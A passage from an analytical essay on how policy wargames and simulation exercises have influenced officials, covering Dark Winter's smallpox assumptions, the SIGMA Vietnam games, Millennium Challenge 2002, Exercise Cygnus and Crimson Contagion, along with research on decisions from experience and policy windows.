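Scientists criticised the exercise mainly for how fast its epidemic spread. Epidemiologists summarise this with the reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* defines the basic reproduction number more strictly, as the average in a population with no immunity and no measures against the disease. In a real outbreak, some people are immune and doctors isolate patients, so the effective reproduction number is usually lower.

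Dark Winter's designers assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each patient infected ten others. The players were shown a slide with a higher historical figure of 13 to 20 people infected by a single case.

That was not typical of the historical record. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The first patients infected a median of two people each, and in about half the outbreaks they infected one or fewer. The median outbreak had four cases in total. Soon after the exercise, CDC researchers Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) also used a much lower number in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. They assumed three infections per patient, which they considered well above historical averages. *Logistics of community smallpox control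 through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible.

A small difference in this number has a very large effect because it compounds with each generation of the disease. The table shows the three generations after Dark Winter's initial 3,000 infections, at two rates, if nothing is done to stop the spread.

| Generation | New cases if each patient infects 10 | New cases if each patient infects 3 |
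|---|---|---|
| People infected in the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| First generation after the attack | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Second | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Third | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

The higher rate is a little over three times the lower one, but by the third generation it produces 37 times as many new cases. If 30% of patients die, as the players' briefing assumed, about 900,000 people die in that generation at the higher rate and about 24,000 at the lower one. The first column matches the projection the players saw at the end. The lower rate would still cause a terrible epidemic, but one much harder to describe as a threat to the country's survival.

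The designers had some reasons for choosing a high transmission rate. American doctors had never seen smallpox and would probably miss the first cases. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that when doctors failed to recognise the first patient, that patient infected a median of five people, and that the median was 15 in outbreaks centred on hospitals. Most Americans had also lost their immunity. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites an earlier estimate of 4.5 to 10.1 for the basic reproduction number, so ten is near the top of a published range. That estimate appears to come from the same study of a Nigerian outbreak that Barrett cites as evidence of a modest rate of spread.

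There was also evidence that a lack of vaccination does not by itself make smallpox spread rapidly. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) noted that in countries where smallpox was not endemic, it had spread mainly to close family members, even when many people were unvaccinated. It also warned that the disease could spread widely before anyone noticed if the first victims moved around a lot.

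Assuming ten infections per case is therefore defensible for the first generation, before anybody knows that smallpox is back, but much less so for later ones, when every hospital is looking for cases, schools are closed and frightened people are staying at home. The designers modelled their epidemic on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, which began when a pilgrim brought smallpox back and probably infected 11 people. If each of them had infected ten more, and so on, the next two generations would have had 110 and 1,100 new cases. The actual outbreak had about 175 cases in total.

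Yugoslavia had plenty of vaccine and an authoritarian government that imposed quarantines. In the scenario, the United States had run out of vaccine, which is the best argument for assuming that the disease would keep spreading. But a model by Meltzer and colleagues suggests that isolating patients could have greatly reduced the spread. The modeled outbreak began with 100 infected people, and each patient infected three others. From the thirtieth day, officials isolated half of the remaining patients with rashes every day, and the outbreak ended after about 2,300 cases without any vaccination. Meltzer and colleagues doubted that a government could enforce isolation on that scale, and recommended combining it with vaccination.

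### Was 12 million doses too few?

Even at the lower rate, the American stockpile would be too small. Meltzer and colleagues found that health authorities in past outbreaks had vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case. The table's slower epidemic has 12,000 cases by the end of the first generation after the attack. Vaccinating 2,155 people for each case would take nearly 26 million doses, more than twice the supply.

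This calculation is crude, because past governments vaccinated to calm the public as well as to stop the disease. Yugoslavia vaccinated 18 million people in response to 175 cases, while the Brazilian city of Utinga vaccinated about 2,200 in response to 246. But the calculation suggests that a player who left Dark Winter believing 12 million doses were too few for a large attack was probably right, and would have been right at either rate.

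The case for a dose for every American was weaker. Meltzer and colleagues concluded that 40 million doses should be adequate, the amount on order before the exercise. Their high estimate was 140 million doses, if each patient infected five people and the response started late. They accepted that public demand could be enormous, but worried that a huge stockpile would take money from other preparations and that officials would be tempted to rely on mass vaccination. Their article came out in the same weeks as the government's contract for 155 million doses.

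### A teaching tool or a forecast

Lakoff argues that the designers chose their assumptions for the effect they would have. Biodefence experts had spent years failing to convey their urgency to officials, who were not used to thinking of disease as a security threat and doubted that an attack was likely. Dark Winter was a teaching tool for these officials. In Lakoff's account, the designers studied 34 European outbreaks and chose Yugoslavia's because it would produce "a cascading crisis", not because its rate was the most likely. They also decided in advance which weaknesses the players should notice, including the vaccine shortage and the lack of plans for coordinating federal and state officials.

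In a 2005 monograph for the US Army War College, Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, argued more broadly that officials and biodefence advocates had systematically exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. He criticised exercises built on worst-case assumptions. He objected to claims about the probability of an attack as much as its consequences, since he thought terrorists would find biological weapons far harder to obtain and make than the advocates suggested.

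The players received conflicting information on this point. One briefing slide said that anyone who had the virus would face no major technical problems in growing and spreading it. A memo to the attorney general and the FBI director said that making such a weapon was far beyond the abilities of any known terrorist group, and that a state was probably behind the attack. Other memos hinted that the state was Iraq. Barrett objects that this brought a political agenda into the exercise. It was unfortunate for frightened officials to absorb that suggestion from a fictional scenario in the eighteen months before the invasion of Iraq.

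Barrett mainly criticises the exercise for leaving out the lessons of Yugoslavia's outbreak. Albanians in Kosovo made up 5% of the country's population but 71% of the cases. They had fewer clinics than other Yugoslavs, and up to 30% of them were unvaccinated. The pilgrim infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 people in his household. Players who knew this might have thought more about ordinary health care in poor places and less about soldiers at vaccination sites. The organisers did, however, warn in their findings that American hospitals and health departments had no spare capacity.

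O'Toole and Inglesby replied to such criticism in a 2002 article with their colleague Michael Mair. They presented Dark Winter as a test of the decisions leaders would face rather than a prediction of how an epidemic would unfold. This is a reasonable defence of the format, since an exercise can be useful even if its scenario never happens. The numbers on the final projection slide were also labelled "highly speculative". The Center for Health Security now goes further and describes the model's inputs as fictional.

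But the designers also defended their infection rate as realistic, judging in the same article that a lower rate would have been unreasonably optimistic and might have led to false planning assumptions. A number that people will use for planning is effectively a forecast. One of the designers' stated aims was to raise awareness of the "scope and character" of the threat among senior security experts, and the scope of an epidemic depends heavily on how fast it spreads. According to Pitt Med, the designers meant to shock influential people in Washington with a realistic scenario, and O'Toole said they "succeeded magnificently".

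The designers could have run the last meeting twice, once with ten infections per patient and once with three. The vaccine would have run short both times, so the players would have learned that the shortage depended less on the infection rate than the three million cases did. The second ending would also have been much less frightening, and perhaps Cheney would never have asked to see the tapes. Dark Winter was right about the stockpile and probably wrong by a wide margin about the epidemic, but its audience had no easy way to tell which finding was reliable. The exercise seems to have persuaded people while misinforming them, at least about the speed of the disease, and the assumption of ten infections per patient contributed to both effects.

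## Exercises whose results were set aside

Dark Winter persuaded officials even though its epidemic probably spread far too fast. Other exercises came much closer to what later happened and changed very little. An official may set a result aside because she doesn't believe it. She may believe it but think that other considerations outweigh it. Or she may agree that something must be done and never do it. Policy stays the same in all three cases, so they are easy to confuse, but a more convincing exercise would help only in the first.

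### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

In early 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, believed that a credible threat to the North's factories would make its leader, Ho Chi Minh, restrain the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. The Pentagon tested this idea in April in the wargame SIGMA I-64. Harold Ford, a CIA analyst who took part, describes the result in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. In the game, the North kept up its pressure on the South despite heavy bombing. The Blue team, playing the United States, then had to either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige.

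Ford calls this a working-level game, played by lieutenant colonels, brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank. More senior people were also involved, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In September the Pentagon repeated the exercise as SIGMA II-64, with principals as the players, and it again ended in a stalemate. The players included Bundy, the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay, and Earle Wheeler, who had succeeded Taylor as chairman. John McCone, the CIA director, attended one session.

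Later writers have made the forecast sound more exact than it probably was. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), a blog post, quotes the historian and general H. R. McMaster as writing that the play ended after five years of fighting, with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam. The United States had close to that number there by the end of 1967. But Ford mentions no such figure, and an official who asked about the April game in 1964 was told that it had covered only sixty days of action. The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting when the Marines would land. In SIGMA II the player acting as president sent Marines on a game date of 26 February 1965, and the actual landing was on 8 March. The dates are close, but a date in a game depends partly on how fast the umpires move the clock.

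The general forecast is hard to dispute. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) traces it to the first SIGMA game in 1962, when the Red team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years". Blue had seemed to be trying only not to lose. Across the series, Blue bombed repeatedly without ending the war.

### Arguing with the umpires

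LeMay "furiously charged that the game had been rigged" on the last day of SIGMA I, according to Ford, who was in the room. Schneider and Ganz report that LeMay, Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, all dismissed the games as useless or biased. One complaint was that the umpires had given airpower too little weight. McNamara thought they had paid too much attention to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. Some players were angry about the umpires' rulings on American public opinion because they could not believe voters would care so much.

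These men had reason to doubt the method. Nobody in the Pentagon knew how much bombing North Vietnam would endure, so the control team had to guess. Someone confident in airpower could reasonably reply that he had learned only what the umpires thought, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that bombing would fail. Repeating the game helped less than it might seem to, because the same agency ran every one. In *Learning Lessons from American COIN games*, Sizer (2025) makes the related criticism that the SIGMA games were indicative rather than predictive, because each was a single event that showed only one possible future.

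LeMay's charge of rigging is less persuasive, because other critics thought the umpires had been too kind to Blue. Ford and a CIA colleague complained to McCone that "facile assumptions" about the effect of bombing had been widespread at the April game, and that the game had seriously underestimated the reaction of Congress, the public and the rest of the world. The Red team was also not always made up of doubters. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that Wheeler led the side playing North Vietnam and made it clear that he would not give in if he were in Hanoi's place. He was the most senior US officer, so his judgement of what an enemy commander would do deserved some attention even from people who distrusted the umpires.

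Officials were not much more receptive to better evidence. The RAND Corporation interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and defectors, so no umpire had to guess at their morale. The researchers concluded that the fighters were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. When they presented this to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense who had played in Schelling's Berlin games, he replied that if it was true, "we are fighting on the wrong side". Mai Elliott, who has written a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, told the Hoover Institution that McNaughton could not believe the findings. The form of the evidence was therefore only part of the reason the exercises' results were set aside.

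### Believed but outweighed

Schneider calls SIGMA a puzzle because it had everything that ought to make a wargame matter. In a 2024 Hoover Institution podcast, she said its results were set aside because people did not believe the control team and because the games came too late, when McNamara already knew what he wanted to do. She also described McMaster's theory that the administration used the games as a hedge, to make the Joint Chiefs feel they had a say. She has found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president.

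Kempster reports that Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a separate study of the bombing plan in early 1964, thought the president probably did read the results. But Kempster treats the study and the wargame as a single project, although Johnson's group reported in March, before either of the 1964 games. Johnson had been assured that people at the highest levels read his own group's report. Without a document to settle the question, Schneider's account is safer.

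Whether the president saw the results may not matter much, since he could have accepted them and still gone to war. Mark Moyar, a military historian, argued at a Hoover Institution event that President Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought the alternative was much worse, because other Asian countries would fall to communism one after another. Robert Johnson similarly said that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative", since a negotiated settlement would probably have led to an early communist takeover. His group had doubted that bombing would work but could not suggest a strategy that would.

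A simple calculation shows how such a belief can make a wargame irrelevant. Suppose an official thinks that losing South Vietnam would do ten times as much harm as fighting for it. The war is then worth its cost if it has more than a 10% chance of saving the country. A game that cuts her estimate of that chance from 50% to 20% has changed her mind a great deal without changing her decision. If she thought the loss was only three times as bad as the war, she would need a chance of at least 33%, and the same game would turn her against it. (The calculation leaves out the extra cost of losing after a large commitment, which Robert Johnson's group warned about.)

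The domino theory was therefore the belief that most needed testing, but the SIGMA games did not test it. The CIA's Board of National Estimates examined it in a memo of 9 June 1964 and concluded that no country in the region, except possibly Cambodia, was likely to fall quickly if South Vietnam and Laos did. By then the theory had been official policy for more than ten weeks, and Ford found no sign that the memo changed anything. Similarly, after the simulated blackout of 2012, senators accepted the danger but continued to disagree about regulation.

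Moyar's explanation seems to me the best single account of the president, and disbelief the best account of LeMay. 

### The officials who listened

George Ball, the under secretary of state, took the April game seriously. At the end of May 1964 he sent his superior, Dean Rusk, a list of hard questions, published as *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to the Secretary*. He asked why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a wargame had just "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". He had already been told that the game was crudely played and that sixty days was too short a time for bombing to work, but he did not find these answers wholly satisfactory. The bombing campaign that began in March 1965 lasted more than three years and did not make Hanoi give up.

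Ball's letter cites the game directly and is dated within two months of it, which is stronger evidence than most claims of influence have. But he had worked on the official survey of Allied bombing in the Second World War, which found that the bombing had a limited effect on Germany, so he probably needed little persuading. In October he wrote a 67-page critique of the whole policy. Ball recalled that Rusk and Bundy dismissed it as an "idiosyncratic diversion" from the question of how to win.

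Schneider and Ganz say that McCone also lost confidence in bombing because of the games. His record doesn't fit that claim well. In early March 1964 he wrote that bombing the North would not win the war in the South. In late May, after the first game, he thought air attacks might be conclusive, and in April 1965 he was still complaining that the planned strikes were too modest. He did warn that sending ground troops would lead to demands for more of them, as the games had suggested. But he hated wargames, according to his former assistant, and attended his one session of SIGMA II mainly because the other senior people would be there.

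### Millennium Challenge 2002

Players who disliked SIGMA could only complain about the umpires, but the people running Millennium Challenge could change its result. US Joint Forces Command held the exercise over three weeks in July and August 2002, with some 13,500 participants and at a cost of about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red forces of an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf.

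Blue's concept of war depended on superior information, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead of radio, which left Blue little to intercept. When Blue demanded his surrender, he assumed an attack was coming and struck first with a large salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats, some on suicide missions. Within minutes he had sunk between 16 and 19 ships, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier.

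After the control team refloated the fleet, it told Van Riper to switch on his air defence radars, which would let Blue find and destroy them, and not to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He also found that his subordinates were getting instructions that contradicted his own. Partway through the exercise, he stopped commanding the Red force and stayed on as an adviser. He complained that the command had advertised free play and then scripted the exercise so that Blue would win, and his complaint soon reached the *Army Times*. He worried that the armed forces would go to war with ideas that nobody had properly tested.

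The organisers replied that a contest with a winner was only one part of the experiment. The live exercises also needed a fleet, and Congress had told the Pentagon to hold Millennium Challenge. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked whether it was better for the losing side to sit idle for the remaining days or to return to play and learn something. Vice-Admiral Marty Mayer, the command's deputy commander, denied that anyone had rigged the exercise.

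Pace's argument justifies the restart, but not the command spokesman's claim that the exercise had validated the main concepts. Once Red could not hide its radars or shoot at the landing force, Blue was almost certain to win whether or not the concepts were sound, so its victory was no evidence for them. The command later conceded in its final report that limits on Red's free play had eventually left the end state scripted.

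Van Riper's first attack was real evidence, though people sometimes exaggerate its strength. It was one surprise attack in a simulation, and the result depended on assumptions about how well the ships could defend themselves. It gave the Navy good reason to worry about swarms of small boats in narrow waters, but it wasn't enough to show that the whole concept of "rapid decisive operations" was worthless. The command could have learned more by running the opening again with the fleet on alert.

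### Exercise Cygnus

British officials did not dispute the result of Exercise Cygnus. Public Health England ran this command-post exercise for the Department of Health over three days in October 2016, with more than 950 participants, including ministers. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The exercise must have been vivid for Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, who later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was asked during it to order the emptying of intensive care beds and refused.

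The official report, finished in July 2017, concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It contained four main lessons and 22 more detailed ones. These included the need for a single overview of how every organisation would respond, emergency legislation ready in advance, a better understanding of how the public would react, and a way to expand hospital and social care quickly.

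In early 2017, ministers agreed a programme of work on these recommendations and set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to oversee it, which the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health chaired jointly. Officials drafted a pandemic bill, and much of it went into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, so the exercise clearly led to something useful.

Most of the rest went slowly. From late 2018 the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the readiness board did not meet for about a year. The Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 detailed lessons by the time the pandemic began. Work on expanding social care was unfinished, and care homes later suffered terribly. Some witnesses argued that the Brexit preparations had helped in other ways, such as by improving the supply of medicines, which may be true but doesn't explain why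 the board stopped meeting.

Because a no-deal Brexit had a date and a pandemic did not, officials could put off acting on the Cygnus report month after month, even if they fully believed it and had never decided that a pandemic was unlikely.

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, found in its first report, published in July 2024, that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its planning concentrated on influenza, and more on coping with deaths than on preventing them. Cygnus had the same weakness, because it started when the disease was already widespread and so the players never had to consider mass testing, contact tracing or a lockdown. A much smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, had dealt with a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it led to little action. Carrying out every lesson from Cygnus would have better prepared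 officials for full hospitals, but it would not have given them a plan to keep hospitals from filling up.

The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a copy and a doctor threatened legal action. Before then, few people outside government knew what the report's 22 lessons were, so few could have asked about them. Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six.

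### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar series of exercises, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, twelve states and many hospitals took part. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus back from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The planners projected 110 million infections and 586,000 deaths.

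The *New York Times* published the findings of a draft report in March 2020. The report found that federal agencies had not known which of them was in charge, states had struggled to work out how to request equipment, American manufacturers could not make enough masks and other supplies, and the health department lacked the money for a severe pandemic. These problems all recurred within months. In March 2020, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

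The department's preparedness office, under Robert Kadlec, had organised the exercise and was responsible for the report. It could carry out few of the remedies itself, because Congress controlled the money and only the White House could decide who would lead. The White House later said it had responded with an executive order on influenza vaccines, which President Trump signed in September 2019. The order addressed a real weakness, but not the shortage of masks or the confusion over who was in charge.

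Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of neglect than Cygnus because officials had so little time to act on it. The main exercise ended in mid-August 2019, and the final report was dated January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading. Hardly any government could have built mask factories in those five months. The earlier failure to restock masks is easier to criticise. Federal officials handed out tens of millions of them during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them, which they could have known without an exercise.

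### Senior players, an accurate result and a vivid experience

SIGMA II had players as senior as any wargame is likely to get, except Proud Prophet. Its forecast was broadly right, and the verbatim record of the series clearly shows that the players were engaged. Cygnus made a minister face an agonising decision and correctly identified several weaknesses. So senior players, an accurate result and a vivid experience are not enough to change policy, even together. They may still help, but these cases can't show how much.

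Accuracy is the least useful of the three at the time, because nobody can observe it until the real event. McNamara could not check SIGMA against a war that had not happened. Hindsight also distorts the list of cases, because people remember SIGMA and Crimson Contagion, which events bore out, but usually forget exercises that predicted disasters that never came, along with the officials who were right to ignore them. Schneider warned her audience at the Hoover Institution against judging a game by whether it predicted the future, and the same caution applies to judging the people who set one aside. Ball had a better complaint against them, which was that they had been shown a serious weakness in their plan, gave brief reasons for discounting it, and did not later check whether those reasons were sound.

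## What the persuasive exercises had in common

Only a few exercises can credibly be said to have changed what a powerful official believed. The case is strongest for Eligible Receiver 97 and Proud Prophet, and weaker for Dark Winter. The three had surprisingly little in common. Weinberger made the main American decisions in Proud Prophet himself, whereas Hamre had not yet started his job when the hackers attacked in Eligible Receiver, and Cheney saw Dark Winter on videotape. Only Eligible Receiver involved an attack on a real system, and only Proud Prophet was free play throughout.

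In the table, the decision-maker is the person who could act on the result. A real event counts if it was roughly the kind the exercise rehearsed and happened within about a year.

| Exercise | Decision-maker took part | Free play | Real system attacked | Messenger had no stake | Remedy ready and affordable | Contradicted a prior commitment | Real event soon after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
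| Berlin games, 1961 | Partly | Yes | No | No | None proposed | No | Yes | Players remembered it |
| SIGMA, 1964 | Partly | Yes | No | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Most players unmoved |
| Ivy League 82 | Watched | Unclear | No | No | Partly | No | No | Unknown |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Probable change of belief |
| Eligible Receiver 97 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Clearest change of belief |
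| Dark Winter, 2001 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably sped up spending |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Partly | At first | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Sponsor unmoved |
| Aurora, 2007 | No | Not applicable | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Slow, patchy action |
| Senate simulation, 2012 | Watched | No | No | No | No | For opponents | Yes | No visible change |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Accepted, mostly not acted on |
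| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Too late to matter |
| House Taiwan game, 2023 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | More attention |

Several entries are debatable. SIGMA's messenger entry is "probably" because an office of the Joint Chiefs ran the exercise, and LeMay, one of the chiefs, wanted the opposite result. The event after Proud Prophet is the Able Archer scare, and historians dispute how serious it was.

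Appleget, Kline and Wirtz (2018) suggest in *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?* that a game has more influence if its players can affect policy, if serious people endorse the findings, and if it responds to a recent provocation or belongs to a series. SIGMA met most of these conditions but still failed.

### Proud Prophet and SIGMA

Both were secret games in which Americans tested an American plan against other Americans, and the plan failed. Weinberger seems to have taken the result seriously, while LeMay, Bundy and McNamara did not.

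One difference is that President Johnson, who would decide on the war, did not play. But LeMay did play, and he concluded only that the umpires were wrong.

Accepting the result would also have required the officials of 1964 to give up much more than Weinberger did. Weinberger had inherited NATO's doctrine and had already written that a nuclear war could have no winners, so he could conclude that the doctrine was dangerous without losing a war or admitting a mistake. Johnson's advisers thought the alternative to fighting was a communist South Vietnam.

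LeMay's game also depended more on its umpires than Weinberger's did, so LeMay could blame the control team for ruling that bombing had not worked. Weinberger gave the order to fire nuclear weapons himself and could hardly blame an umpire for it. He also played in secret, so he could change his mind without anybody watching.

Two games are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The records are also unequal, because someone wrote down LeMay's anger at the time, whereas the account of Weinberger's reaction comes from two sympathetic insiders decades later. A verbatim record might make Weinberger look more like LeMay.

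An older exercise allows a cleaner comparison because two audiences saw the same result. Appleget and colleagues describe an American exercise near Hawaii in February 1932, in which Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded the attacking force. He brought two aircraft carriers through heavy seas without lights or radio and sent 152 aircraft against Pearl Harbor on a Sunday. American officers argued about whether he had succeeded, and the defenders made little use of the lesson. Japanese observers wrote reports that later writers credit with influencing a 1936 Japanese study, which recommended opening a war with a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor.

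The exercise was equally realistic and accurate for both audiences. But to accept its result, the Americans would have had to admit that their defences were poor, while the Japanese gained an idea. This supports the view that a prior commitment makes people harder to persuade, although Japan's naval aviators might have thought of the attack anyway.

### Eligible Receiver and the Senate

Eligible Receiver and the 2012 Senate simulation both included an imaginary attack on the power supply. In both cases, the director of the NSA helped present the danger, the messengers wanted something from their audience, and real hackers struck within months. So neither a disinterested messenger nor a real attack explains why Hamre acted and the Senate did not.

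The obvious difference is that the NSA's red team really broke in, but many senators accepted the danger without a break-in. Hamre also had authority over the networks he wanted to protect, whereas private companies owned most of the networks that worried the Senate.

The Aurora test helps separate these explanations. It was a real attack, like Eligible Receiver, but it concerned privately owned equipment, as the Senate's problem did. The response resembled the Senate's much more than Hamre's. The real attack probably did a lot to convince Hamre, but his control over the remedy did more to determine what happened next.

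### Which features mattered

Almost by definition, an exercise can persuade an official of a claim only if she does not already believe it and thinks the exercise could have ended differently if the claim were false. Free play, a real target and a disinterested messenger all help meet the second condition, but she may not need all three. Hamre had little reason to trust the NSA, but he could examine its evidence for himself. Dark Winter had none of the three, but anyone could check that the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine, and the government acted on that part of the exercise.

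A ready and practical remedy seems almost necessary for prompt action, though not for belief. The only two exercises with a plain "yes" in that column are Eligible Receiver and Dark Winter, and both preceded real policy changes. In each case the remedy placed little burden on the person ordering it, even if others later had to give up control of their networks or risk the side effects of a vaccine.

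Contradicting an official's prior commitment weakens an exercise's persuasiveness more than any other feature. No official in the table clearly gave up a position he had publicly defended. Proud Prophet is the closest case, but Weinberger's public position had softened before the exercise began.

Senior players probably help, but they also appear in several failures, and their influence lasts only as long as they stay in their jobs. In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, the head of US Central Command, held a game called Desert Crossing about what would follow the collapse of an enemy government. Appleget and colleagues report that officials from the agencies concerned played it and found they needed to plan together before any invasion. Zinni ordered the planning to begin, but it had made little progress when he left in 2000. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, almost nobody at the command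 had played the game.

### Stories that people act out

Wargame designers often say that games persuade because players live through a story instead of reading one. Perla and McGrady, two analysts who design games for a living, call this a "synthetic experience" in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011). They argue that readers of fiction briefly believe what they read, before a slower mental process separates the real from the invented. Players have less chance to detach themselves from the story, because they have to make decisions and explain them to other people, which makes them partly responsible for what happens. Afterwards they know the events were imaginary, but the feelings those events caused may persist.

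One step in this argument is shaky. On this account, people check information more carefully when they might have to act on it, so a player who has to act might become more sceptical. Perhaps acting inside a game doesn't have this effect, but no evidence is given for that.

The experimental evidence is thin. In one study, some students read a plain account of how George Washington became the first US president, and others read a version written to create suspense. The second group took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, although they already knew it. Perla and McGrady admit that the experiment "doesn't prove much".

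Their best political example is President Bill Clinton, who was so alarmed by *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, that he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. The White House held a wargame on biological terrorism in March 1998. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting in April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. According to the book they cite, the novel affected him more than everything he had learned from official sources. But this is better evidence that stories can change beliefs than that taking part in an exercise can, because Clinton read the novel. The same is true of Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*.

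A story can have these effects without being true. Perla and McGrady recognise the danger and criticise Dark Winter's infection rate. They suggest that a smaller outbreak, for example among pregnant women, could have put the players under similar stress without exaggerating the threat. That scenario would have represented smallpox more accurately, but the players' alarm would still have depended on the designers' choice of victims. Perla and McGrady also want designers to focus more on consequences than on probabilities. This makes sense for training a leader to cope with a crisis, but it is poor guidance for deciding how much to spend on preventing one.

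Robert Levine had a related worry in 1964, when he debated crisis games with Thomas Schelling and William Jones in a series of RAND drafts described in *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). He thought players might come to see the scenario they had played as more probable than all the others. Schelling replied that games could reveal things no analyst could work out alone. Someone who hides a face in a drawing, for instance, can't judge how hard it is to find, because he already knows where it is. Both men could be right, since a game may show an official a weakness she had missed and also lead her to overestimate how likely it is to matter.

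### Experience of rare dangers

Psychologists have found that people treat a rare event differently depending on how they learn about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students a series of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half pressed buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each gamble paid, then chose one to play for real money.

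In one problem, the students could take three points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points. Of those who read the odds, 48% chose the gamble, compared with 20% of those who had learned from experience by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The students who read the odds acted as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who learned from experience acted as if rare events were less likely than they were.

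The main reason was that the button-pressers stopped early. The typical student tried the gamble with the 32 points seven times, and 18 of the 25 never saw it pay out. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such small samples explained the whole effect. But Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error alone would produce.

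If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, about two thirds of officials with twenty-year careers will never see it happen. An exercise gives them the missing experience, which may be why it affects them more than another year without a disaster.

An exercise may also affect officials too much. An official who had seen no disaster in 20 years and counted the exercise as one more real year would put the rate at one in 21, or nearly 5%, which is more than double the true rate. The students' buttons paid out at the true odds, but the designers of an exercise decide what the players see.

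Hertwig and colleagues did not test simulation exercises, and their students played for cents. Their results also do not fit well with the common complaint that officials ignore written warnings, because the students who read the odds gave rare events too much weight. One possible explanation is that officials' briefings seldom include a probability.

### Disasters and policy windows

Two theories from political science explain how an exercise could affect policy without changing anyone's beliefs. John Kingdon interviewed 247 people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics coincide. He called these moments policy windows. The windows close quickly, so advocates keep proposals ready.

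A focusing event, such as an earthquake or an oil spill, can create an opportunity to change policy. Thomas Birkland, who studied these events in the 1990s, found that disasters alone were often not enough. Earthquakes led to more serious policy debate than hurricanes did, partly because an organised community of earthquake experts had ideas ready.

This fits Dark Winter well, because the biodefence experts had a specific proposal ready when the 11 September attacks came. It also fits Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, and even Cygnus had some success of this kind with its draft pandemic bill.

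A real event can also favour the other side. In August 1964, between that year's two SIGMA games, reports of attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin led Congress to authorise the use of force. The advocates of bombing had a plan ready, but Robert Johnson admitted that the sceptics had none.

The theory's weakness is that people usually identify a window by the policy that passed during it. Before the Senate's second vote in 2012, the attack on Aramco looked like a perfect focusing event for the cybersecurity bill. If the bill had passed, the attack would probably be a textbook example of one.

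### The trouble with famous cases

Most of these exercises are famous because of what happened afterwards, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose that 40 of 400 exercises had a senior official among the players, and that one in ten changed policy, with or without a senior official. There would be four successes with senior players and 36 without. If writers remember all four because the players were famous, but only three of the other 36, their readers will find seven successes, four of them with senior players. Those readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that senior players make an exercise more likely to change policy.

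The table includes failures, but that helps only a little, because people also remember failures selectively in hindsight. Proud Prophet may also be unusual among nuclear games. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified Cold War games and found that players generally chose not to use nuclear weapons, partly from fear of retaliation and partly from concern for their reputations.

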